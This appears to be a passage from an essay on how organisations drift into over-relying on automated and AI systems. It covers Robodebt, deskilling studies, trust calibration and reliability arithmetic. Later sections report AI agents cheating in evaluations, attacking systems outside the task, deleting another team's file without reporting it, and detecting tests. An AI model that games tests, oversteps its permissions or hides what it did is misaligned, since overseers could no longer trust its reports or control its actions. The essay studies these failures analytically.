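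In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled officers at Social Services in 2015, and Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary there, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission did not refer either of them for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove a crime. It cleared four others of corrupt conduct. According to ACOSS (2026), they included Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services. The Royal Commission had concluded that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask an obvious question, and that Campbell knew the proposal was misleading but stayed silent.

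When someone conceals a practice, that is good evidence that they, at least, have not come to see it as normal. Someone who removes the word "averaging" from a document to avoid a legal objection still knows the objection exists. By contrast, NASA managers put the words "acceptable risk" on their charts.

Avoiding advice is harder to classify, because it is a failure of duty but does not require a plan to deceive anyone. In 2018 a law firm sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. The department paid the bill but never had the opinion finalised and did not act on it. The Royal Commission thought the official responsible had probably dithered because she knew her superiors would not welcome the advice.

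Other parts of the story are much closer to Vaughan's theory. Before Robodebt, staff had occasionally averaged someone's income, usually with the person's agreement and with other evidence that the result was about right. Two of the officials who devised the scheme said they thought averaging was lawful because the department had "always" used it, and the Royal Commission found no evidence that they knew otherwise in 2014. They had extended a precedent to a very different situation, as NASA did when it used a review of eroded seals to justify flying after gas had leaked past one. The Commission also found that the belief in averaging as a lawful, long-standing practice was so entrenched at Human Services that lawyers at every level were unable to question it.

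The deception made this belief easier to hold. Ministers and officials who had not misled the Ombudsman could cite his report as independent proof that the scheme was sound. In 2018 a new head of Human Services asked more than once whether it was lawful, and her chief lawyer told her that it was. By March 2019, in the Royal Commission's view, she had received enough information to raise doubts, but she told the Ombudsman that the legal position was not uncertain. A few people's misconduct can therefore make many others sincerely but mistakenly confident, and an investigator may find both in the same organization.

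Robodebt still lacks two features of normalization. First, the government changed its standard abruptly rather than relaxing it gradually over a long run of apparent successes. It went almost directly from investigating 20,000 cases a year to a plan for 866,857, and it changed the evidence, the burden of proof and the role of staff at the same time. Second, newspapers reported the harm so widely from January 2017 that no one could then say the departures had not yet caused any. Beach therefore regarded the case for deliberate or reckless wrongdoing as stronger from 2017 than in 2015.

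The all-or-nothing rule in the Netherlands fits Vaughan's emphasis on conformity better than Robodebt does. Tax officials who demanded full repayment were applying a rule that the highest court had approved, and every new judgment gave them another reason to think it was right. But the rule was their official standard, so this was less a case of normalized deviance than of officials faithfully following a bad standard. By contrast, the 2024 inquiry found that officials had disregarded legal limits and failed to apply safeguards when they used nationality and unproven suspicions, though that alone does not show how many of them knew they were breaking the law.

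A shifting baseline may also explain part of the Dutch case. If officials gradually came to call mistakes fraud, those who joined the tax authority later could have learned this harsher usage as normal. The inquiry's findings are compatible with this explanation, but testing it would require comparing what longer-serving and newer officials thought "fraud" used to mean.

Neither scandal depended on advanced AI. Robodebt's central calculation was simple division, and in the 2015 version staff handled the cases without the online system. The Dutch risk model did learn from data, but people chose to use nationality, stopped the payments and upheld the demands in court. Even a perfectly fair model would have sent some parents into a system that could take back a year's benefits over a small shortfall. In Australia, automation mainly reduced the cost of accusing someone to almost nothing, which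 let the department make hundreds of thousands of accusations without first finding out whether they were true.

### How outsiders ended both schemes

From December 2016, Australian journalists reported on incorrect debts and their effects on people. Their reports led to the 2017 changes but did not end the scheme. The minister, Alan Tudge, and his department fought back in the media and used information about people who had complained. The Royal Commission called this use of information an abuse of power.

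Two court cases forced the government to answer the legal question it had avoided. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in February 2019, Human Services recalculated it to zero in the hope of ending the case. But government lawyers had to assess her claim, and in March they advised that averaging had no legal basis in her situation. They also recommended asking the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who reached much the same conclusion in September. By then a second recipient, Deanna Amato, had sued. The government settled her case in November, and the court declared that averaged tax data was not enough to establish a debt. Unlike the tribunal's rulings, the declaration was public and clearly applied to everyone.

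Dutch parents also needed outsiders who could look beyond single cases. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws obtained internal documents and reported on the affair from 2018, and a few members of parliament kept demanding answers. In October 2019 the Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing rule. For years it had read the law as requiring full repayment, but it now decided that the same wording allowed partial repayment.

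People outside the tax authority also helped cause the scandal. The 2024 inquiry found that journalists and members of parliament had earlier pushed for a tougher policy on fraud, and that judges had knowingly ignored the policy's devastating results. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024) reports the committee's view that the political climate had become so harsh that the hunt for fraudsters went on for years largely unnoticed. Judges and reporters who shared that climate for a long time held the authority's work to much the same standard as the authority itself did.

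## Loss of the expertise needed to judge AI decisions

In 2014, the Australian government could learn that income averaging produced wrong debts because its staff still calculated debts by hand, so analysts could compare the two results. After a system has made the decisions for long enough, an organization may have nobody left who can make that comparison. People keep the skill of checking decisions through practice, and the system now does the work that used to give them that practice. Delegating decisions can therefore weaken people's ability to notice when the delegation is failing.

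In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about industrial plants and cockpits. Designers often automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, then leave the operators the tasks they could not automate, usually watching the machine and taking over if it fails. After months of only watching, an operator is out of practice, yet has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than usual. The operator also lacks a feel for what the process is doing. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came in up to half an hour early to get that feel.

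Monitoring is also difficult because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert the operator to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Bainbridge's most serious objection was that companies install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to check those decisions. The operator can judge only whether the decisions seem acceptable, and may not know enough to judge that.

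Bainbridge also noted that the people who supervised early automated plants had once run them by hand. The systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. A good record of human oversight in those years may therefore be a poor guide to how well oversight will work when the original staff have gone.

Deskilling includes both losing a skill and never acquiring it because a machine does the work. Institutions may also stop employing people who have the skill. A refresher course might be enough for an expert who is out of practice, but not for a newcomer who never learned the skill, and training doesn't help an institution that has abolished the job.

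### Experts who stop practising

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average. All had learned to fly on basic instruments, but only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which control movements to make) switched off.

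The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, but they did much worse at keeping track of where they were and what they had to do next. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six did not fly the published heading after abandoning the landing.

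The researchers also disabled the warnings that identify failed instruments and introduced three faults. Pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but they often failed to investigate. When one altimeter lagged, five pilots did not check the others, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. The researchers then blocked the airspeed probes, as ice had done on Air France 447. All but one pilot followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times.

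The study did not test the same pilots before they began using automation, so it cannot show how much skill they had lost. But the pattern matches a 1971 experiment in which pilots who stopped flying for four months kept their hand-eye skills while their thinking skills deteriorated significantly. This is a problem for oversight of AI, because a supervisor mostly needs the thinking skills. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots might keep their thinking skills by actively following what the computer does. Pilots whose minds wandered more often made more navigation errors, though this correlation does not prove that mind-wandering caused the errors.

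The best-known medical example concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, which they used on some days and not others. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 procedures they did without AI in the three months afterwards.

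Something other than AI may have caused this fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many procedures. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the two groups of patients probably remained. She also points out that the study does not report how long doctors spent looking, which can greatly affect what they find. Even with AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, no more than before they had the system. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, although more of them were men, who tend to have more adenomas.

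*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss of skill. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change from the first period to the last. But the less experienced doctors' last period came about 17 months after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden some deskilling.

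Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once AI is gone. Doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience are also unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. If the Polish decline was real, the doctors were probably paying less attention. Extra practice might not fix that, since they were already doing almost half of their procedures without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study, so deskilling is not an established fact in medicine.

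Skills can fade further over longer periods. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### Newcomers who never learn

Programmers learn partly by making mistakes and working out what went wrong, and they can end up doing less of both when they use an AI assistant. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with a code library they had never used, and gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Scientific American, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group was not significantly faster, although all its members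 finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and found six ways of using the assistant:

| What the programmer did | Programmers | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly asked AI to fix or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked questions at first, then let AI write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
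| Had AI write all the code from the start | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and because the programmers chose their own approach, those who asked for explanations may have been better learners anyway. The study also used a chat assistant based on an older model, GPT-4o. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to reduce learning further, because their users do not even have to think about what to ask.

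Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger experiment on fractions, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They gave some participants an AI assistant for 11 problems, then removed it without warning for the last three. Among the 585 people in the analysis, those who had used the assistant solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for those who never had it. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. These two groups had done about equally well on a test at the start, but they too had chosen how to use the assistant.

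The session lasted about 15 minutes, so it provides little evidence about permanent harm. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues, in which high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed to guide students instead of answering for them reduced the harm. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people likewise improved less when AI took over their reasoning.

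AI also lets people do work they could not have done before. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 36.9% of them described such work. But someone who could not have written a program may struggle to tell whether it is right. Choudhuri argues that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, which leaves the developer to judge it. Newcomers who have never seen a thorough check may not know that one is missing, a form of generational amnesia that makes the lack of skill harder to notice.

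### Where future experts come from

An institution can lose its expertise without any of its experts getting worse, if it doesn't replace those who retire. If AI does the routine work, a firm needs fewer beginners, and that work is how many beginners used to learn. The firm's output can keep rising while its current experts stay. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that the data now collected on AI adoption show how people use existing skills far better than whether they are forming new ones. It concludes only that large-scale erosion of learning by AI would be hard to see, not that it is already happening.

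Mathematics may be among the first fields to show how AI that can do expert work affects the supply of experts. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, collected anonymous answers from 268 graduate students and postdocs at almost 60 institutions. About 70% said they were now less likely to stay in academic mathematics. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese report on the survey, adds that more than three quarters felt the pace of AI was reducing their motivation for research. Over half of those who used AI in their research disliked using it, and many paid for it themselves, largely because they feared falling behind.

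The survey began as a questionnaire for one department and spread from there, so people who were worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. It also records what respondents expected to do, not what they did. Mathematicians who leave a university can still read a proof, at least for a while, but they no longer train the next generation there, and a university that later decided it needed them could not quickly replace them.

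### Which skills people can afford to lose

People can lose many skills without great harm if they can still notice failures and cope until someone repairs the system. Satellite navigation has made people worse at finding their own way, but a driver who arrives at the wrong address usually realizes it at once and can ask for directions. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz for a similar reason. They reasoned that people can easily fix syntax errors with AI or a web search, and that remembering such details will matter less in future.

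A doctor who overlooks an adenoma gets no immediate sign of the mistake, and cancer may appear years later. Bainbridge warned that an automatic system can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until nobody can control the fault any longer. She therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. When they do, people can safely give up more of their skill at the work.

### Checking a result without being able to produce it

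Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 × 97 does. If checking is generally so much easier than doing, people could lose the ability to do a task and still supervise a system that does it. In an example from mathematics, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, after it had been open for 167 years. DeepTech reports that the proof ran to about 17 million lines of code, and that a proof checker had verified it before people understood how it worked.

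This works when people can state exactly what counts as correct and have an easy way to test it. Most decisions that people delegate do not meet these conditions. A reviewer at an insurer can quickly check the arithmetic in a refused claim, but to find out whether the AI system ignored an important medical letter, the reviewer has to read the file and know which letters matter.

The programming experiment also suggests that people who stop doing a task don't necessarily keep the ability to check it. Shen and Tamkin tested debugging, code reading and conceptual understanding because people need these skills to supervise AI, and the group that used AI did worse. Even skilled reviewers may have less information to judge by in future. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning.

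### Using AI to check AI

People can ask a second AI system to look for errors in the first one's work. Anthropic's automated code review, for example, produced substantive comments on far more code changes than the company's engineers had before. An organization that refused such help would probably miss more errors.

How much a second system helps depends on whether it makes different mistakes. If each system misses 10% of errors and their misses are independent, only 1% of errors get past both, but if they miss the same ones, 10% still do. Systems built on the same model could easily miss the same errors. To find out, someone has to plant errors and see which ones the reviewing system catches. That person must know the work well enough to invent realistic errors and to decide which system is right when they disagree. This takes far fewer experts than checking every decision, so an organization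 with good AI review can safely have fewer, but it still needs some.

### Keeping skills in use

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift or, if that was impractical, practise on a simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. The tests of Boeing 747 pilots support her advice. Those who said they sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

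Tests without AI can at least show who has a skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site that does not enforce limits on AI. Its results are consistent with the idea that contests that ban AI select people who use it to support their practice and screen out those who use it in place of practice. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want universities to rely more on talks, oral examinations and mentoring, and less on papers alone, because AI can now produce a decent result within an hour. Etingof (2026) also advises beginners to keep up with the mathematics in anything they discuss with AI.

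People may not have to give up AI to keep learning. In the experiments with code and fractions, those who asked for explanations or hints did about as well afterwards as people who had worked alone. But learning this way takes effort, which people often use AI to avoid. In an early trial of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the group told to work without AI used it anyway. In the next trial, with stricter instructions, about 25% still did.

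Training also costs money, and its value is hardest to see where automation works best. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. After years without trouble, a manager could easily approve cutting an expensive programme that nobody seems to need, and people might not notice the difference until an operator had to take over.

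## When growing reliance on AI is justified

A long run without trouble can also mean that a system works well. Hospitals let junior doctors operate with less supervision as they gain experience, and few people would call that drift. The strongest objection to comparing AI with NASA's seals is that people ought to give a system more authority as it proves reliable. Calling this deviance assumes that the old standard was right, and it may not have been. If an insurer's AI system had become more accurate than its staff, having staff decide every claim would mean more mistakes and longer waits for customers.

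Small steps and relaxed rules do not in themselves show that anything has gone wrong. But a drifting organization can also point to past successes, so people need some way to judge how much reliance on AI those successes justify.

### Calibrated trust

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People who trust a system too much rely on it where it fails. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its automated navigation had malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. People can also trust a system too little and lose its benefits, as in some paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

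Reliance on an AI system should grow when the system improves. An insurer that checks an improved system exactly as it did three years ago may be as badly calibrated as one that has stopped checking.

Trust can also be more or less specific. Someone with highly specific trust might let an AI system draft letters to customers but not decide which medical evidence to believe. A good record at drafting letters can easily raise people's trust in the whole system, including parts they have never tested.

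Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that can support trust: how a system has performed, how it works and what its designers meant it to do. Engineers can often use the properties of steel to predict how a bridge will behave. Nobody understands the inner workings of a large language model nearly that well, so its users have to rely heavily on its past performance.

### What a clean record proves

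Suppose a system has the same chance *p* of failing at each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials would be less than 5%.

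The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger's last flight. That record ruled out only a loss rate above roughly 12%, or about one flight in eight. Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100, while managers put it at around 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, he pointed out, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The clean record was compatible with both estimates and with much worse ones:

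| True chance of losing a shuttle on each flight | Chance of 24 flights without a loss |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (managers' estimate) | 99.98% |
| 1 in 100 (engineers' estimate) | 79% |
| 1 in 25 (failure rate of earlier rockets) | 38% |
| 12 in 100 (the upper bound) | 5% |

The third figure comes from Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, who counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights. NASA officials dismissed the comparison because those rockets had no crew, and wrote that the probability of success for a crewed mission was "necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The shuttle flew 135 times and lost two crews, about one in every 68 flights, so the engineers had been much closer to the truth than the managers. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to support the managers' figure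 from the flight record alone.

NASA had more evidence about the shuttle's risk than the number of safe returns. Feynman argued that if the risk was not tiny, faults and near failures would appear well before a disaster. Seven of the 24 flights had returned with damaged seals between booster segments, so the record was clean only if nothing but a lost shuttle counted as a problem.

The same arithmetic applies to everyday delegation. A programmer who has watched an AI agent run 100 commands without harm can rule out only rates of harm above about 3%. At that rate, an agent that ran 200 commands a day would do something harmful about six times a day. If an insurer checks 3,000 randomly chosen decisions and finds no serious error, it can rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, but a system that makes a million decisions a year could still make up to 1,000 serious errors. The insurer would have to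 ask how much harm those errors do and how many its staff would have made.

### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Some systems must fail far less often than that. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common requirement that an airliner system cause fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

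Littlewood and Strigini calculated what an observer with no prior opinion about a program should conclude from watching it run without failure. After *t*₀ hours, the observer should put the chance that it will run for another *t* hours at *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), which gives it an even chance of lasting as long again. To give it an even chance of lasting a billion hours, the observer must first see a billion hours without a failure, which would take more than 100,000 years on one machine. Someone who already had good reason to trust the program would need less testing, but that reason would itself need evidence. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a person who tests a program for 1,000 hours can end up expecting it to run for a million only by more or less believing that beforehand.

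Finding and fixing faults also has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In data from one command and control system, the average time to the next failure rose about 3.6-fold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and thought their basic message still held. Cheaper computers had made it possible to run far more tests in simulation, but this made it more important that the simulation and the automatic check of its results were right. They also denied having set one numerical limit for all software, since the dependability people can demonstrate varies with the system and the evidence they can collect. AI developers can test a model on an enormous number of tasks, but the results are a good guide to real use only if the tasks resemble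 it.

Using a system can be justified even when nobody can prove how reliable it is. Littlewood and Strigini note that a moderately reliable surgical robot could reduce risk where human surgeons often fail or cannot operate at all. Safeguards outside the software can also keep its failures from becoming disasters. Under draft British guidelines for nuclear power in the early 1990s, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. They had to get any further safety from separate mechanisms. A company could likewise let an AI agent do more work without giving it access to the company's only backups.

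### When earlier successes stop counting

The 3/*n* rule works only if the trials are independent, the system keeps doing the same task, and somebody notices any failures.

A thousand claims for broken phone screens test an AI on only one easy kind of decision, and reveal little about how it would handle disputed injury claims. Copies of the same model share its flaws, so an input that fools one copy will probably fool the others. Attackers deliberately look for such inputs, whereas the rule assumes that cases arrive by chance. Some faults also have no effect until conditions change. Knight Capital's servers held dangerous old code through years of trading before a reused signal activated it.

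A new model is a different system, even if it keeps the old name and permissions. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even an attempt to fix a fault can introduce a worse one, and that people can gain confidence in the changed program only by running it for a long time. A developer's track record is limited evidence. If all ten products made in the same way have met the required standard, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is 11/12, or about 92%. This assumes that the new product is of the same kind as the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are.

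Widening a system's task, like changing the system itself, means that earlier evidence may no longer show it is safe. For example, Boeing's tests of the original MCAS flight-control software could not show that the stronger, low-speed version was safe.

Tests can also mislead if a system behaves differently during them. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognized an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. A language model can also detect clues that it is being tested. If its behaviour depends on those clues, more tests containing them will not show what it does in real work. Random checks of real tasks are better evidence, provided the model cannot tell which tasks people will check.

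A model that exploits a flaw in a test can seem to have an ability it lacks. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all its capability evaluations. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that five models tried to cheat in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs in the institute's cybersecurity tests, for example by searching the internet for answers or attacking systems outside the task. The models did not always admit this when asked. The institute had people check its published results for cheating, but a company that only counted completed tasks would record many of these runs as successes.

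### Near misses that look like successes

People also tend to count close calls as successes. In an experiment in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), participants, including students and NASA employees and contractors, rated a project manager whose decisions had led to success, a near miss or failure. They rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from those after a failure.

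In further experiments, people who knew about near misses chose riskier options than people who did not. They felt safer but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure, which makes their behaviour hard to defend as learning from experience. Surviving a close call can be good evidence of safety if it reveals a margin that nobody knew about, as when a bridge holds an unexpectedly heavy load. But people who have learned of such a margin should think failure less likely and be able to say what prevented it. The experiments used described situations, so they do not show how strongly near misses affect a team that investigates them properly.

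A long record of success does not have to make people careless. Feynman saw no sign that standards had slipped in NASA's shuttle software team. Before each flight, a separate group tested the software as a suspicious customer would. If the group found an error at that stage, NASA treated it as very serious and studied how it had arisen, even though nobody had been in danger. This had happened only about six times. Managers had recently suggested cutting the tests, which they thought unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history. Feynman objected that even a small change to one program could cause errors in another.

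AI users could record near misses in a similar way. The evaluation group METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and did something deceptive. The catalogue can show people what to guard against, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from it because the number of other tasks the agents did and the number of unreported incidents are unknown.

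### Mammograms and hurricanes

Breast cancer screening is a good example of an AI system earning trust. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial with nearly 106,000 women. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, according to Lund University, one or two radiologists read it depending on the system's risk score. The system also marked suspicious areas for them.

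The main danger was that radiologists would miss cancers that were later found between screenings. The researchers decided in advance to count AI-supported screening as no worse if the rate of these cancers was at most 20% higher than with two readers. The rate was 12% lower, with statistical uncertainty ranging from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported screening therefore met this standard, but the trial did not show that it reduced these cancers.

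AI-supported screening also caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. On these results, sending fewer mammograms to a second reader did not lower the standard of screening. Requiring two human readers and no AI would have meant more work for radiologists and more cancers missed at screening.

The trial supports using AI while a radiologist still reads every mammogram. A hospital that wanted AI to clear some women without a human reader would need separate evidence. A hospital would also need to check again if it installed a different model or radiologists came to depend on the AI's marks.

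Hurricane forecasts are easier to check because forecasters can compare them with the actual storm within days. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. In that year's Atlantic season, Google DeepMind's model was among the most accurate at predicting storms' paths.

Forecasters can compare several models on every storm, and a model cannot influence the weather it is scored against. Forecasters also keep the final decision, so they can give less weight to a model that starts to do badly. Still, each season has a limited number of storms, and forecasts made six hours apart for the same hurricane are far from independent. A few good seasons may not show how a model will handle a storm unlike earlier ones.

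### Trust does not pass from one model to another

AI agents for general office work are much harder to judge, partly because they differ so much. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published tests of 20 models on ordinary tasks that gave them opportunities to cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

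OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). A company that had come to trust the best of these agents and switched to the worst to save money would face almost 80 times as much cheating on such tasks.

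The developer's name is also an unreliable guide to whether a model will cheat. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. In the UK institute's tests in July, Anthropic's models had cheated less than OpenAI's, while in Gray Swan's tests the best OpenAI model did better than any of Anthropic's. These results do not contradict each other, since the models and tasks were different, but a ranking from one test may be a poor guide to the ranking in another. People also cannot assume that a more capable model will be more honest. CyberScoop reports that cheating in the institute's tests was unrelated to capability, and that researchers attributed it to how developers had trained the models.

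The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes a warning about higher-stakes settings. If a model cheats when asked to tidy up files, people have good reason not to let it handle a payroll. But tidying files honestly doesn't by itself justify giving it that job, because a payroll might offer different opportunities or temptations to cheat.

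### Adapting as people did to earlier technologies

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly against expecting a loss of control. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and say this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They compare it with electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but slowly enough for institutions to adapt. They expect AI's largest effects to take decades, because better methods have to become useful products, and people then have to adopt those products and reorganize their work. They also expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs.

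In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stress that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, which gives people many opportunities to influence the result. They want many of the limits on an AI system's power to be outside the system, where it cannot remove them by improving itself. They also say that adapting will be hard and that nobody can reliably predict AI's social effects, so they recommend making institutions resilient enough to react to harms they did not foresee. They think drastic measures against superintelligent AI would do more harm than good if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

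In many ways, the history of aviation supports growing reliance on automation. Regulators, airlines and manufacturers learned from accidents, and flying became much safer as automation spread. Stock exchanges likewise added trading halts after the Flash Crash. But those failures were visible, society could survive them, and people still knew how to respond. Robodebt's harm also became public, but the scheme ran for years afterward because officials would not act on it.

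Narayanan and Kapoor show that people have opportunities to keep control, but not that they will use them, and drift is a reason they might not. A manager whose job is to control AI will have little control if they approve whatever it proposes. The expected pace matters too. Programmers went from copying snippets to supervising teams of agents in about three years, which left little time to learn from each step. But programming is only one occupation, and it builds its own tools, so it may be a poor guide to the whole economy. Slower industries could still learn from its mistakes.

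### Telling earned trust from drift

A safe step and a dangerous one can both follow years of success. It is more useful to ask how people decided that the successes were enough:

| Question | Earned trust | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| When did people decide what counts as a failure? | Before they saw the results | Afterwards, or never |
| How long is the record? | Long enough to rule out the failure rates that would matter | Long enough to make people feel safe |
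| What does the record cover? | The present system doing the present task | An earlier version or an easier task |
| How would people learn of a failure? | They see the outcomes or check a random sample | They wait for complaints |
| What do they do after a near miss? | Find out why it happened | Count it as a success |
| What do they compare the system with? | People or other systems on the same cases | Last year's practice |
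| What would make them restore the old checks? | A result they have named in advance, while they still have the staff to do it | Nobody has asked |

How strictly to apply these criteria depends on the possible harm. A person can reasonably let an AI agent sort holiday photographs after trying it twice, as long as the originals are safe. Before a company lets an agent delete its records, it should want good answers to every question in the table, both for that step and for the whole series of steps. Developers who give their own agents more authority face the same questions.

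A system that fails the criteria may still be safe, because people can drift into relying on a system that happens to work well. An insurer that stopped reading files without ever deciding to could test whether that was justified. It could define a serious error, draw a random sample of recent claims, and have experienced staff decide them from the full files before seeing the AI system's conclusions. If the system did as well as the staff, the insurer could keep its present practice on the basis of evidence rather than habit. If it did worse, the insurer would learn this while it still employed people who could do the work.

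## What the record of AI development and use shows from 2024 to 2026

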